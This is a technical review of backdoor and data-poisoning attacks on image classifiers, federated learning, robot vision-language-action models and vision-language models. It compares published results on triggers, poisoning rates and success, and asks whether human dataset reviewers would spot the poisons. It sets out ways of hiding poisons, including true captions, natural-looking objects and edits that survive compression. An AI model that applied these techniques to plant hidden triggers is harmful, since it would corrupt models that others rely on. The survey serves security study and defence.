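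In federated learning, participants train copies of a model on their own data and send only the changes in its weights to a central server, which averages them. The attacker controlled one participant out of 100 and multiplied its changes a hundredfold to offset the averaging. After one such contribution, the shared model classified almost all the test pictures as birds, although the effect then faded. The test used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs, so it shows little about how the model would classify other striped cars.

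The attack's success also depended more on control over training than on the photographs. When the attacker trained normally on the same poisons, a single contribution failed to create the backdoor. Data poisoning alone needed about 20% of the participants to match what the stronger attack achieved with 1%. The pictures also didn't have to get past a reviewer, because federated learning keeps each participant's data private and nobody else would see a car labelled "bird".

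The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that the other participants' pictures resembled green cars more than striped walls, so their training overwrote the green-car backdoor sooner. Small rotations have the same drawback when used as triggers.

In *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for a larger supply of suitable photographs. They counted how often objects appear together in ImageNet and in Open Images, which lists the objects in each picture. In Open Images, jeans appear often enough with guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas, horses and several other objects to serve as a trigger. The researchers relabelled the pictures containing the trigger and left the rest alone.

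With 20% of the training data poisoned, the three triggers tested in Open Images had an average attack success rate of 68%. The backdoored models classified 72% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 79% for models without a backdoor. This attacker controlled only the data, so the result is more relevant to dataset review than the racing-stripe result.

These pictures are unedited, but a reviewer can easily reject a motorcycle labelled "guitar". An attacker could instead collect only correctly labelled pictures of guitars that also show jeans. A reviewer checking these poisons one at a time would find it very hard to fault them, but neither paper tests whether they create a useful backdoor.

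### Objects placed in front of the camera

For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 pictures, indoors and outdoors, of ten volunteers with and without seven ordinary accessories. They trained three face-recognition networks with 25% of the data poisoned. The table gives the attack success rates. A network without a backdoor would score about 10%, because there were ten people to choose from.

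| Accessory | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

Earrings look natural, but they were the least effective trigger because the networks gave the most weight to the middle of the face. Digitally moving the earrings onto the face raised their success rate with VGG16 from 69% to 99%. Moving sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate from 99% to 81%.

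The attack also worked when the attacker supplied pictures of only ten of the 75 people in a dataset. Sunglasses still succeeded every time and the bandana 98% of the time, but the success rate for white tape fell to 68%. An earlier paper, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), reports complete success with real sunglasses for two of the people tested, using 40 poisons, though reading glasses were harder to use.

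A photograph of someone in sunglasses is unsuspicious in most collections of faces, but these poisons were labeled with another person's name. The main experiment had about 428 clean training pictures, or 43 per person, so a poisoning rate of 25% means about 143 poisons. In the target person's folder, a reviewer would see the same accessory in roughly three quarters of the pictures, most of them of other people. The volunteers included men and women of several ethnicities, so even a reviewer who knew none of them would probably notice the mismatch.

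Wenger and colleagues found that they could avoid much of the work of taking thousands of photographs by digitally adding sunglasses or a bandana to the training pictures. Real accessories then triggered the backdoor about as reliably as digital ones.

### Objects added by editing

Wang and colleagues, who added the harnesses and red flowers to photographs of dogs, name four properties that a good trigger should have:

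- Visible: the change is large enough to see.
- Semantic: the trigger means something in the scene and exists in the real world.
- Sample-specific: its shape, size and position vary from picture to picture.
- Compatible: it fits the rest of the picture.

They compared eight earlier attacks against this list, and none had all four properties. For example, a patch of black and white squares is visible but has no meaning in the scene. Compatibility is similar to plausibility, except that it does not depend on the label.

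A generative model edited the objects into existing photographs, and an automatic check rejected poor results. The researchers used 15 breeds of dog and 11 kinds of food, and poisoned 5% of the training data. They tested the backdoors on edited pictures and on 100 photographs of each real object. The last column gives the results at a poisoning rate of 30%.

| Trigger | Success with edited pictures | Success with real objects | Real objects, 30% poisoned |
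|---|---|---|---|
| Red flower (dogs) | 95.7% | 65% | 89% |
| Harness (dogs) | 89.7% | 61% | 83% |
| Nuts (food) | 93.9% | 60% | 81% |
| Strawberry (food) | 91.2% | 62% | 83% |

Real objects worked about 30 percentage points less often than edited ones. The models may have learned how the editing program draws a flower as well as what a flower looks like. The gap was smaller in a test on faces. With 1% of the data poisoned, an edited bandana worked 99.0% of the time and a real one 91.6%.

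### Why an object can survive blur and compression

Wang and colleagues argue that a visible trigger should survive image processing better than a faint one. For example, suppose an attacker adds noise that alternately raises and lowers neighbouring pixel values by 8 levels, and a blur then replaces each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours. A pixel that was 8 levels too bright is now off by (−8 + 8 − 8)/3, or about 2.7 levels too dark, so the pattern keeps only a third of its strength and its sign is reversed. If a flower instead raises 40 neighbouring values by 100 levels each, the same blur changes that increase only at the flower's edges.

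In the tests with the red flower, compression and added noise disabled almost all the invisible triggers, while the flower remained the most effective trigger overall. Sunglasses and bandanas also kept working as triggers in face-recognition tests when Wenger and colleagues blurred the pictures, compressed them or added noise.

Visibility only partly explains whether a trigger survives printing. Wang and colleagues also printed poisoned test pictures and photographed the prints. The red flower still worked 97.6% of the time, but the success rate of a plainly visible black-and-white patch fell from 99.6% to zero. The patch had looked the same in every training picture, whereas the flowers varied, so the model probably learned the patch's exact appearance. WaNet's warp worked on 76% of the prints, but that model classified only a third of ordinary prints correctly. These figures are rough because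 they appear to come from a test of only 42 dog pictures.

This robustness could also help poisons, since websites often compress and resize uploaded pictures. But the experiments distorted only the test pictures, so they don't show how well a backdoor forms when the training pictures are processed the same way.

### The trial with 40 people

Wang and colleagues tested whether the edits looked genuine by explaining the attacks to 40 people and asking them to pick out the poisoned pictures. Each person saw ten poisoned and ten clean pictures for each attack, which gave 800 answers per attack. The other attacks included WaNet, which warps the picture; SSBA, which adds faint noise that differs from picture to picture; and blending, which overlays a faint cartoon image.

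| Attack | Poisons flagged | Clean pictures flagged | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted harness | 41.5% | 44.0% | 51.3% |
| WaNet | 57.7% | 28.5% | 35.4% |
| SSBA | 66.3% | 34.8% | 34.3% |
| Blending | 98.0% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

Participants could not tell the inserted harnesses from real ones, but they did better than guessing on the other attacks.

The fooling rates are not comparable, however, because participants were doing different tasks. Every clean picture used for the harness attack showed a dog in a real harness, so participants had to judge whether a harness was fake. The clean pictures for the other attacks were ordinary ones from the dataset, so participants had to judge whether a picture contained any sign of tampering.

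If the harness test had also used ordinary dog pictures, and one of the ten clean dogs had worn a harness, participants who knew about the trigger could have flagged every harness and made one mistake in 20, a fooling rate of 5%. Reviewers who didn't know about it might have flagged nothing, since harnesses are normal on dogs. The trial tested neither situation. It is reasonable evidence that the edits looked natural, but it doesn't show that an object is harder to spot than a warp.

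The labels are a bigger problem. In describing the trial, Wang and colleagues mention pictures and instructions but no labels, so participants apparently did not see any. In the poisoned dataset, all these dogs were wrongly labelled "Maltese dog", which could reveal the poisoning however convincing the harness looked.

The wrong labels would also have been easy to find. The training set had 19,500 pictures, 1,300 for each breed. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attacker moves 975 pictures of other breeds into the Maltese class, making up about 43% of it. Anyone who looked through a few dozen pictures in that class would notice the problem.

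The trial also tested only ten poisons, all with the same kind of object, so a few unusually good or bad edits could have changed the result despite the 800 answers. It didn't include the red flower.

### Finding an object that suits the scene

An attacker who wants a backdoor to work on many kinds of picture needs an object that looks normal in all of them. Wang and colleagues tried this with a dataset of animals and vehicles. A collar looks normal on a dog but not on a lorry, so they put collars only on the animals. The backdoor worked well for the animal classes, but the attacker had to leave out the vehicles.

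Adding an object convincingly can be difficult even when the pictures all show similar things. A language model suggested 14 objects that might naturally appear with food, and the researchers tried adding each one to a sample of food photographs. Only four objects passed the automatic check more than half the time. Nuts passed in 86% of cases, a bowl in 24% and ice cubes in 5%. These figures depend on the editing program the researchers used. Better programs should raise them, but can't make an object look natural where it doesn't belong, such as a collar on a lorry.

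Attackers who select existing photographs don't have to edit objects into them, because the objects were really there. But suitable photographs can be scarce. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and one study used only 12 that showed cars in front of striped walls. Attackers who use real objects can arrange any scene they like, but they have to photograph it.

### When innocent pictures set off the backdoor

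An ordinary object is a convenient trigger, but it also appears in pictures the attacker had nothing to do with. If a model labels any image containing a red flower "Maltese dog", a holiday photograph with a red flower in it can set off the backdoor by accident.

Suppose users send this model 10,000 innocent photographs of dogs, none of them Maltese, and a real red flower sets off the backdoor 65% of the time. The expected number of accidental activations is

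number of pictures × share containing a red flower × success rate

If one picture in 200 contains a red flower, the model gives 10,000 × 1/200 × 0.65, or 32.5, wrong answers. The table compares this with a more common and a rarer trigger that work equally well. The last column gives the chance that a developer sees at least one accidental activation when testing the model on 750 such pictures.

| How often the object appears | Accidental activations in 10,000 pictures | Chance of at least one in 750 |
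|---|---|---|
| 1 picture in 20 | 325 | Almost 100% |
| 1 picture in 200 | 32.5 | 91% |
| 1 picture in 10,000 | 0.65 | 5% |

A developer might not recognise what had happened. If one picture in 200 contains a red flower, the backdoor lowers accuracy by only about a third of a percentage point, and a classifier that is right 90% of the time makes many other mistakes. But a user who noticed that several dogs beside red flowers had all been labelled Maltese might well report it.

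A model trained with a bandana as the trigger might also respond to similar objects, such as a scarf, which could make the problem worse. For *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger and colleagues discarded people, hands, eyes and other human-related triggers because they could easily appear in a picture by accident.

*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) proposes two measures of accidental activation for attacks in which the trigger is meant to work only for certain people, called the source class. The suspicion rate measures how often the trigger makes the model misidentify anyone else as the target. The false positive rate measures how often a similar object activates the backdoor for someone in the source class. The paper treats the suspicion rate as more important because an innocent person wearing the same sunglasses could expose the attack. It also acknowledges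 that an attacker cannot anticipate every similar object.

An attacker can make the backdoor go off by accident less often by choosing a rarer object as the trigger, but this makes the poisons stand out more. In a large dataset, a reviewer would hardly notice 500 dogs with ordinary leads, which would set off the backdoor constantly. An unusual lamp would almost never set it off by accident, but the reviewer might well notice the same lamp beside 500 dogs.

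Some attackers may want innocent pictures to set off the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe one who makes cars mistake a certain roadside advertisement for a stop sign. Every affected car that passes the advertisement then makes the mistake without further action by the attacker. They contrast this with a special hat or pair of glasses that only the attacker has, which lets the attacker control when the backdoor operates.

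Common triggers are also easier for a defender to guess. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a method for finding worn triggers, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, in a backdoored network. The method put the right object among its top five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for simple trial and error.

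### Accessories, rooms and robots

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses more realistic scenes. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) brings edited-in objects, such as black sunglasses on a person's face, to federated learning. In a follow-up, *Color Matters*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) changed only the colour of the accessory. They trained a model to recognise hair colour, with two malicious participants out of ten, and measured how often masks and sunglasses made the model give the attacker's answer.

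| Accessory | Attacker's answer | White accessory | Black accessory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Blond | 91.7% | 84.7% |
| Mask | Black | 91.3% | 99.9% |
| Sunglasses | Blond | 94.1% | 87.9% |
| Sunglasses | Black | 93.0% | 96.6% |

The mask colour closer to the target hair colour worked better in all four comparisons, by 3.6 to 8.6 percentage points. The black mask's results with blond as the target varied a lot between runs, so that difference is less certain than the others. An attacker can pick the more effective colour with little loss of plausibility, since black and white masks are both common.

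A trigger can also be an arrangement of objects. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses the spatial relation between two objects in a scene, so neither object has to be unusual. The backdoor still activated 0.47% to 3.92% of the time on video frames where the objects did not have the required relation. Many of these errors came from arrangements that were close to the required one.

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave such a model backdoors that respond to the robot's surroundings. Some triggers were object states, such as an inverted cup or an open drawer, and others were background details, such as a white bag or a person in a plaid shirt.

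The experimenters poisoned 10% of the demonstrations used to train the model and counted any failed task as a success for the attacker. In four sets of simulated tasks, their subtler attack, which nudges the arm slightly off course, made the robot fail 64% to 100% of the time when the trigger was an object's state and 67% to 100% of the time when it was in the background. Without a trigger, the same models failed 1% to 18% of the time, so the lower attack figures include some failures that would have happened anyway. On a real robot arm, a white bag in the background made the gripper miss an ink bottle.

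The inverted cup was quite a specific trigger. In one set of tasks, the model failed every time with the inverted cup, but only about 10% of the time with a cup that was upright or on its side. It failed about 2% of those tasks with no trigger present, so a few of the failures with the other cups were probably accidental activations. A plaid shirt could be much less reliable for the attacker because visitors wear them and other checked clothes may look similar, though the paper doesn't report testing this.

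An and colleagues describe their triggers as exceptionally difficult for people to detect, but they did not test this on people. Their attacker trains and releases the model, so the poisons never have to pass a dataset review. That leaves people near the robot, who might notice something but would have little reason to worry about an open drawer.

*AttackVLA* (2025) uses a trigger that combines an object with a particular phrase in the instruction. The object is a popcorn container in simulation and a blue cube on a real robot. When both the object and the phrase are present, the robot carries out a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. Requiring both should make accidental activation rarer, but it also means the attacker has to influence what somebody tells the robot.

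Defences for robots are easier to design when the trigger is separate from the robot's task. *TrustVLA* (2026) aims to find compact visual triggers and let the robot carry on with its task. If the trigger is inseparable from an object the robot needs, the aim is only to detect it cautiously and fail safely.

*State Backdoor* (2026) argues that visible triggers are unreliable for robots because real surroundings vary too much. Its attack instead uses the starting position of the robot's arm as the trigger, and the paper reports success rates above 90% across five models and five real tasks. The attack needs no added object, so a reviewer looking for an odd cup or bag would find nothing.

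## When the picture comes with text

A reviewer of a classifier's training data checks each picture against a single label. A training example for a vision-language model pairs the picture with a question and an answer, or with a caption of several sentences, and the picture could contradict any detail in that text. An edit that turned two cyclists into three would pass review under the label "bicycle" but not under a caption that included the number of cyclists.

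Text can also help the attacker. Reviewers of image-text pairs mostly check whether the text fits the picture, so an accurate caption gives them a reason to move on.

Four attacks on vision-language models differ in how they split the alteration between picture and text. BadSem, from *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, uses a contradiction between the picture and the question as the trigger. Concept-thresholding poisoning, from *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), changes the answers but no pixels. *CBV* keeps the text and regenerates part of the picture. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also uses true text, but keeps the change to the picture within the usual limit of 8/255.

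| Attack | The picture | The text | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadSem, altered question | Unedited | Ordinary question, absurd answer | No, the question mentions something absent |
| BadSem, altered picture | One object recoloured or replaced | Ordinary question, absurd answer | No, the question mentions something absent |
| Concept-thresholding | Unedited | A stock phrase in the answer | Yes, apart from the phrase |
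| CBV | Main subject partly regenerated | Ordinary | Yes, if the edit preserves the details |
| Shadowcast | Faint noise | Ordinary, but dwells on one idea | Yes |

### Answers that give the poison away

In concept-thresholding poisoning, the trigger is something the photograph already shows, such as a dog. The photograph is genuine, and its caption describes it but also contains the phrase "bad model with backdoor injection". In the question-answering version, the answer is "banana". A reviewer could reject most of these poisons from the text alone.

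Shen and colleagues also tried replacing the phrase with the single word "potus" and with a web address. These worked 50% to 100% of the time, depending on the trigger object. A web address might pass for stray text in a caption from the web, but the same address in hundreds of captions would look odd.

BadSem has the same weakness. In one example, the picture shows a cat in a green tie, and when asked what colour tie the dog is wearing, the backdoored model answers "Bomb". The poisons that teach this behaviour all have the attacker's chosen word as their answer. The smallest experiments mixed 50 poisons with 5,000 clean examples, so someone who read 100 examples at random would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one poison. A search for the word would then find the rest.

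Researchers use such phrases partly because a program can count them. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that compares 12 attacks, uses almost the same phrase as Shen and colleagues to stand for any malicious insertion, such as an advertisement. This is a reasonable way to measure whether a backdoor forms, but the success rates are for poisons that a careful reader would throw out, and a subtler text might not work as well.

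The benchmark gives some reason to expect a difference. With about 1% of the data poisoned and a trigger in the question's wording, models learned to produce a fixed refusal or a fixed closing phrase at least 99.6% of the time. When they had to replace "car" with "banana" in an otherwise normal answer, the success rate ranged from 18% to 78%. Even that swap isn't a believable error, and none of these backdoor experiments tests an answer that is merely wrong, such as "blue" for a green tie, which a tired reviewer might accept.

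### Attackers who also control the training

Shen and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to the training pipeline as well as the data. They used this access to make the poisons count for more in the training loss. The results below are for LLaVA with 1% of a small captioning dataset poisoned:

| Weighting factor for the poisons | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 33% |
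| 100 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The backdoor needed a very large extra weight to work reliably, and someone who only contributes examples cannot set that weight, so the 0% figure is probably the most relevant for them. BLIP-2, an older vision-language model, needed a smaller extra weight, and the main experiments used a factor of 10 for it.

With the extra weight, the attack succeeded on 95.8% to 100% of captions from LLaVA across three datasets, and on 83.0% to 100% from BLIP-2. These rates were sometimes based on few pictures, because only those that strongly showed the trigger object counted. Shen and colleagues illustrate the method with an example of 30 such pictures in a test set of 1,000.

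An attacker who runs the training doesn't have to hide poisons from reviewers, and may not need poisons at all. In a second attack, Shen and colleagues removed every example that mentioned cats, then tampered with the model's internal representation of concepts related to cats. After training on COCO, a large captioning dataset, the model left out the word "cat" in 98.9% of the cases where a clean model used it, often writing "dog" instead. The rate was 34.1% with a much smaller dataset. The remaining pictures and captions were all genuine, so even a perfect review would have found nothing wrong with them.

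Shen and colleagues tested concept-thresholding against one defence, a network that compresses and rebuilds each picture before it reaches the model. The rival attacks, which add patches, noise or a second image, failed. The concept trigger kept working, as object triggers do in classifiers, because the rebuilt picture still shows the same concept, such as a dog.

### Questions that don't fit the picture

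BadSem assumes a weaker attacker, who can add examples to a dataset but knows nothing about the model or how its developers will train it. The experimenters started with 5,000 clean examples from each of two question-answering datasets. They then changed either the question or the picture so that the two contradicted each other about colours or objects. The table gives the range of attack success rates across four models in the first results column and two in the second.

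| What the attacker altered | 5 poisons per 100 clean examples | 1 poison per 100 clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Colour in the question | 99.7–100% | 82.2–99.7% |
| Object in the question | 99.2–99.9% | 88.9–96.0% |
| Colour in the picture | 92.3–98.6% | 43.7–88.5% |
| Object in the picture | 91.0–98.4% | 62.0–84.7% |

The paper reports average success above 98%, though the results at the higher rate average 97.6%. The attack clearly works at that rate and usually works at the lower rate too.

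An attacker with only one attempt should expect a lower success rate than the table gives. For each test example, the experimenters tried several contradictions, such as asking about a blue, a purple and a green utensil when the real one is red, and counted a success if any of them set off the backdoor. If each attempt worked 70% of the time independently of the others, three attempts would give a score of 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%. A stricter measure that counts every attempt also rose with the number of poisons, so the effect is real.

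Altering the question worked better than altering the picture. It also leaves the photograph unchanged, so a reviewer who looked only at the picture would find nothing wrong. The question about the dog's tie reads normally too, and only a reviewer who compared it with the picture would notice that the animal is a cat.

Even then, the contradiction alone is weak evidence of an attack, because people make such mistakes. The paper mentions children who call every tablet an iPad and colour-blind people who name the wrong colour. A dataset might also include questions about absent things to teach a model to point out the error. The example is suspicious because the answer is "Bomb". If the answer were "There is no dog in the picture", a reviewer would probably keep the example.

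The same everyday mistakes could set off the finished backdoor by accident, for instance when a user misremembers the colour of a car. False activations were rare when the words and the picture agreed, but the colour version was less precise than the object version. With two poisons per hundred clean examples, LLaVA wrongly gave the attacker's answer to 6.8% of the questions in one dataset that matched the picture's colours. Adding clean examples with correct colour questions reduced these errors from over 4% to under 0.5% in one test. This made the backdoor harder to notice in use, and a reviewer would have no reason to object to the added examples.

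The experimenters tried two defences on the finished models. Instructing the model to explain when a question made no sense had almost no effect. Further training on 500 clean examples lowered the attack's success rate by at most about 10 percentage points, and never below 80%.

Checking the data looks more promising. To confirm that their contradictions were real, the experimenters kept only those that at least two of three ordinary vision-language models detected. A defender who repeated this check with the same models should therefore find nearly all of these poisons, but would also flag honest mistakes. The paper doesn't test this as a defence or report a trial with reviewers.

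### True text as cover

Xu and colleagues argue that developers curate fine-tuning data more carefully than the huge collections used for earlier training. Reviewers would then be more likely to notice text that doesn't match its image, which gives an attacker a reason to use accurate text. The attacker they consider can add examples to the data but can't control training.

A Shadowcast poison might be a photograph of a healthy meal with a caption that truthfully explains why the meal is healthy. Faint noise added to the photograph makes the model's vision encoder represent it much as it would represent junk food. The model then learns to associate that representation with praise for healthy food, and later describes real junk food as nutritious. This isn't a backdoor as defined here, because ordinary photographs of junk food cause the error without an added trigger.

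The other three tasks were to make the model confuse Donald Trump with Joe Biden, confuse a car's engine warning light with its low-fuel light, and describe children playing video games as doing something good for their physical health. Xu and colleagues report that as few as 50 poisons can be enough. With 3,500 examples in the clean dataset, 50 poisons would make up about 1.4% of the total.

Each caption is true but not quite neutral, since Xu and colleagues wrote the texts to emphasise the idea they wanted the model to learn. A caption about the vitamins in a meal reads like a food blog, so a reviewer who saw only one or two probably wouldn't notice anything odd. A reviewer might notice if they read fifty of them together in a small collection of general picture descriptions.

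*CBV* makes a much larger change to the picture. Its attacker publishes a poisoned dataset in a public repository and has no access to the models that people train on it. The aim is a backdoor that makes a model write "dog" when a triggered picture shows a person. In one example, the model describes three dogs sharing a meal at a dining table where three people are sitting. With 5% of the data poisoned, the success rates were:

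| Model | Captioning | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.8% | 84.9% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 83.8% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| InstructBLIP | 87.7% | 85.6% |

Five earlier clean-label methods, designed for classifiers, succeeded only 5% to 15% of the time in the same tests. Four dirty-label methods reached 88% to 95%, so keeping the text true did not lower the attack's success rate much. The attack needed a substantial share of the data, because success on LLaVA was about 60% with 2% of the data poisoned and close to 80% with 4%. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions also fell, from 78.2% to 74.9%.

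The paper doesn't count Shadowcast as clean-label, because Shadowcast needs new texts and cannot work by changing only the picture in an existing pair. Xu and colleagues call it clean-label because the text matches the picture. Both attacks are clean-label in the sense used here. The difference would matter to a reviewer with an older copy of the captions, who could spot Shadowcast's new texts by comparing the two versions but would find no changes in CBV's captions.

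### Do CBV's pictures look natural?

CBV's poisons are meant to look natural and don't have to stay close to their originals, which is the right aim when reviewers don't have the originals. The paper gives similarity scores only for reference. The average SSIM, on which identical pictures score 1, was 0.71 when the edit was confined to the most important region of the picture and 0.55 when it could spread everywhere, but SSIM is a poor measure of how natural a picture looks.

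The evidence that the poisons look natural consists of example pictures. The appendix adds more examples and similarity scores, but no ratings by people. It also calls the changes imperceptible, which is a different claim from saying they look natural. Similar confidence about recoloured pictures proved misplaced when people judged them one at a time in a test.

An attacker who confines the edit to the region most important to a model avoids adding noise to the background, where it is easy to see. But that region is often the main subject, which is also where a reviewer will look. If the caption mentions a woman in a red shirt, the reviewer will check the woman and the shirt, and a misshapen hand or a shirt of the wrong colour would make the picture more suspicious. It is not known how often CBV's edits cause such errors.

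The paper also argues that earlier attacks leave visible noise even though they obey a norm bound. Its examples, including Shadowcast, have noisy spots in the background. This contradicts Xu and colleagues' description of their Shadowcast poisons as visually indistinguishable from the originals, but fits earlier findings that people notice faint noise in smooth areas such as skies.

The comparison may have been unfair to Shadowcast. The experimenters gave all the rival methods a "perturbation rate" of 0.1. If this is an L-infinity limit on pixel values between 0 and 1, it is more than three times the limit Xu and colleagues used, and the noise would be easier to see. To check this, people could rate both sets of poisons, each made under its own normal limits.

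The trigger in CBV is less novel than the poisons. An attacker sets off the backdoor by adding a faint, norm-bounded pattern to the input image. A visible patch also worked, with a 78% success rate on captioning, compared with 84% for the pattern. The paper doesn't try an ordinary object or a colour cast as a trigger, so it doesn't show that an attacker can combine natural-looking poisons and true captions with a natural-looking trigger.

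Its four defence tests also concern the trained model rather than the dataset. Removing up to 10% of the network's neurons left the backdoor intact but began to harm normal performance. A method that tries to reconstruct the trigger detected only about 30% of the backdoors, and two other detection methods could barely distinguish triggered pictures from clean ones. None of the tests compressed the triggered pictures, although compression has disabled most faint triggers in experiments with classifiers.

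### Results that depend on the task and the model

Estimates of how well Shadowcast works vary widely. In the CBV experiments, which replaced people with dogs, it succeeded 56% to 58% of the time on captioning and 63% to 66% on questions. In *BackdoorVLM*, which replaced cars with bananas, it never succeeded. *BackdoorVLM* attributes this to Shadowcast being designed to swap similar concepts, such as one politician for another. That seems plausible, since faint noise can presumably make a picture of one politician resemble another more easily than it can make a banana resemble a car. An attacker who relies on true text and faint noise may therefore have a limited choice of targets.

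The benchmark also found that vision-language models learn text triggers much more readily than image triggers. With about 1% of the data poisoned, added words or sentences worked at least 97.6% of the time for four of the five behaviours tested. A small patch of noise in the picture never worked more than 37% of the time. When the trigger combined a word with a patch, the word alone was often just as effective, so the models were mostly responding to the word.

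This may help reviewers who read the text, because several of the text triggers were nonsense words. But one was an ordinary sentence about having watched a film, placed at the end of the question. Although the sentence is unrelated to the picture, people do add stray remarks to their questions, so a reviewer might keep it, just as they would keep a photograph with a flower in it.

BadSem is an exception to the dominance of text because its trigger depends on both the words and the picture. The benchmark doesn't include BadSem or study how to detect poisoned data.

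Success also varies between models, and a newer or larger model may be easier or harder to poison, depending on the trigger. In the benchmark, a faint cartoon blended into the whole picture worked 70% to 97% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 but only 30% to 72% on the newer Qwen2.5-VL. In the BadSem experiments, a small white square in a random position worked more than 86% of the time on Llama 3.2 Vision, the largest model tested there, and less than 3% of the time on LLaVA-1.5.

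The newest model in these experiments is Qwen2.5-VL, from early 2025, and most models have between 2 and 11 billion parameters. None of the five papers attacks Qwen3-VL, Molmo2, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or any model released in 2026.

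## How people judge plausibility, and what trials with reviewers found

Reviewers who cannot see the original must judge a picture by what they know about photographs, the objects in them and the rest of the dataset. Most research on this ability was done outside dataset review, such as in experiments with edited photographs or computer-generated faces. A few trials have shown people poisoned training images and asked which to reject. The trial closest to a real review used tiny pictures, and its changes to correctly labeled pictures were mostly faint noise.

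### What makes a picture look wrong

An edit is easier to notice if it breaks a physical rule. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017) compared physically impossible edits with possible ones. The impossible edits included a shadow on the wrong side of a face and a bridge whose top leaned at a different angle from the rest. The possible ones included whiter teeth and a boat added to a river. In the first experiment, 707 people each judged ten photographs of different scenes, half of them edited. They recognised 60% of the edited photographs and 72% of the originals, and they caught more of the impossible edits than the possible ones.

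People can miss impossible lighting if the error is small. Nightingale and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Farid and Bravo with computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. When shadows ran in opposite directions, people spotted the problem nearly every time. When the shadows came from two lights on the same side of the room, people did only slightly better than guessing. Reviewers would probably notice an edit if the flower's shadow pointed the opposite way from the dog's, but they might miss a shadow that was a few degrees off.

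People who suspected an edit often could not find it. In the first experiment they located 45% of the edits on a grid of nine boxes, where guessing would be expected to locate 24%. A reviewer who has to give a reason for discarding a picture might therefore keep one that looks vaguely wrong.

The size of an edit only weakly predicted whether people detected it. Nightingale and colleagues measured size as the average colour difference between each edited photograph and its original in Lab colour space. Its correlation with detection was 0.34, so it explained about 12% of the variation in detection. With only 30 edited photographs, even that correlation could be due to chance.

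People remember the usual colour of some objects, so they can notice a wrong colour without seeing the original image. One attack tested by Fazlija and colleagues turned a green lizard an unrealistic red, and people rated that attack's pictures the least genuine of the six attacks they saw. Viewers can also notice when an object is in an unlikely setting, such as a boat in a kitchen.

A reviewer can catch a wrong label just by recognising the object, without any skill at spotting edits. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) gave poisoned datasets to professional labellers in *META-SIFT*, and the labellers caught most of the wrongly labelled poisons but very few of the correctly labelled ones.

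### Faults in generated pictures

Attackers who use a generative model to edit or make a poison also risk leaving rendering faults. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, showed 1,664 people portraits one at a time and asked whether each was real or generated. The generated portraits came from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, both available in July 2025. People were right 85.2% of the time on average. The cues they mentioned most often were a painting-like look, the texture and a general feeling. Among phone users, those who looked at texture scored about four percentage points higher than those who didn't, after adjustment for age, sex and other strategies.

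In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), people told real photographs from pictures made by the generator Midjourney with 54% accuracy, in cases chosen to be difficult. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people got 69% right on everyday scenes and 60% on more sensitive ones. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), on synthetic legal evidence, describes a large study across several countries in which people often did no better than guessing.

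The choice of pictures probably explains much of this range. An attacker can discard failed edits before anybody reviews the dataset, so results on carefully chosen pictures are more relevant. Results also depend on the reviewers and their devices. Kim and Kim found that people on computers scored 3.65 points higher than people on phones, and that accuracy on phones fell by about 0.6 points with each year of age.

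These figures are for pictures that a model generated in full. In an edited photograph, only the added object can show rendering faults, which may make the edit harder to spot.

### Sensitivity and readiness to flag

A reviewer who flags every picture catches every poison, even if they can't tell poisoned pictures from clean ones. Signal detection theory therefore separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell altered pictures from clean ones, from readiness, which is how willing they are to answer "suspicious" when unsure.

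The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of altered pictures flagged) − z(share of clean pictures flagged)

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. Someone who flags 84% of altered pictures and 16% of clean ones has a d′ of 2, and someone who flags both equally often has a d′ of 0. Readiness is measured by

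c = −½ × [z(share of altered pictures flagged) + z(share of clean pictures flagged)]

which is positive for people who are reluctant to flag and negative for people who are quick to do so.

In the first photograph experiment, people flagged 60% of the edited photographs and 28% of the originals. These rates have z values of 0.25 and −0.58, which give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.83 and a response bias (c) of about 0.16. Nightingale and colleagues report 0.80 and 0.16.

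In a second experiment, the researchers took new photographs and asked 659 people to point to a possible edit in every picture, including those they believed to be genuine. People recognised more of the edited photographs than before (65%), but they also flagged 42% of the originals, and d′ fell to 0.56. Their c was −0.07, so they had become slightly too quick to flag. Having to search every picture for an edit may have made them more suspicious, although the change of photographs could also have affected the results.

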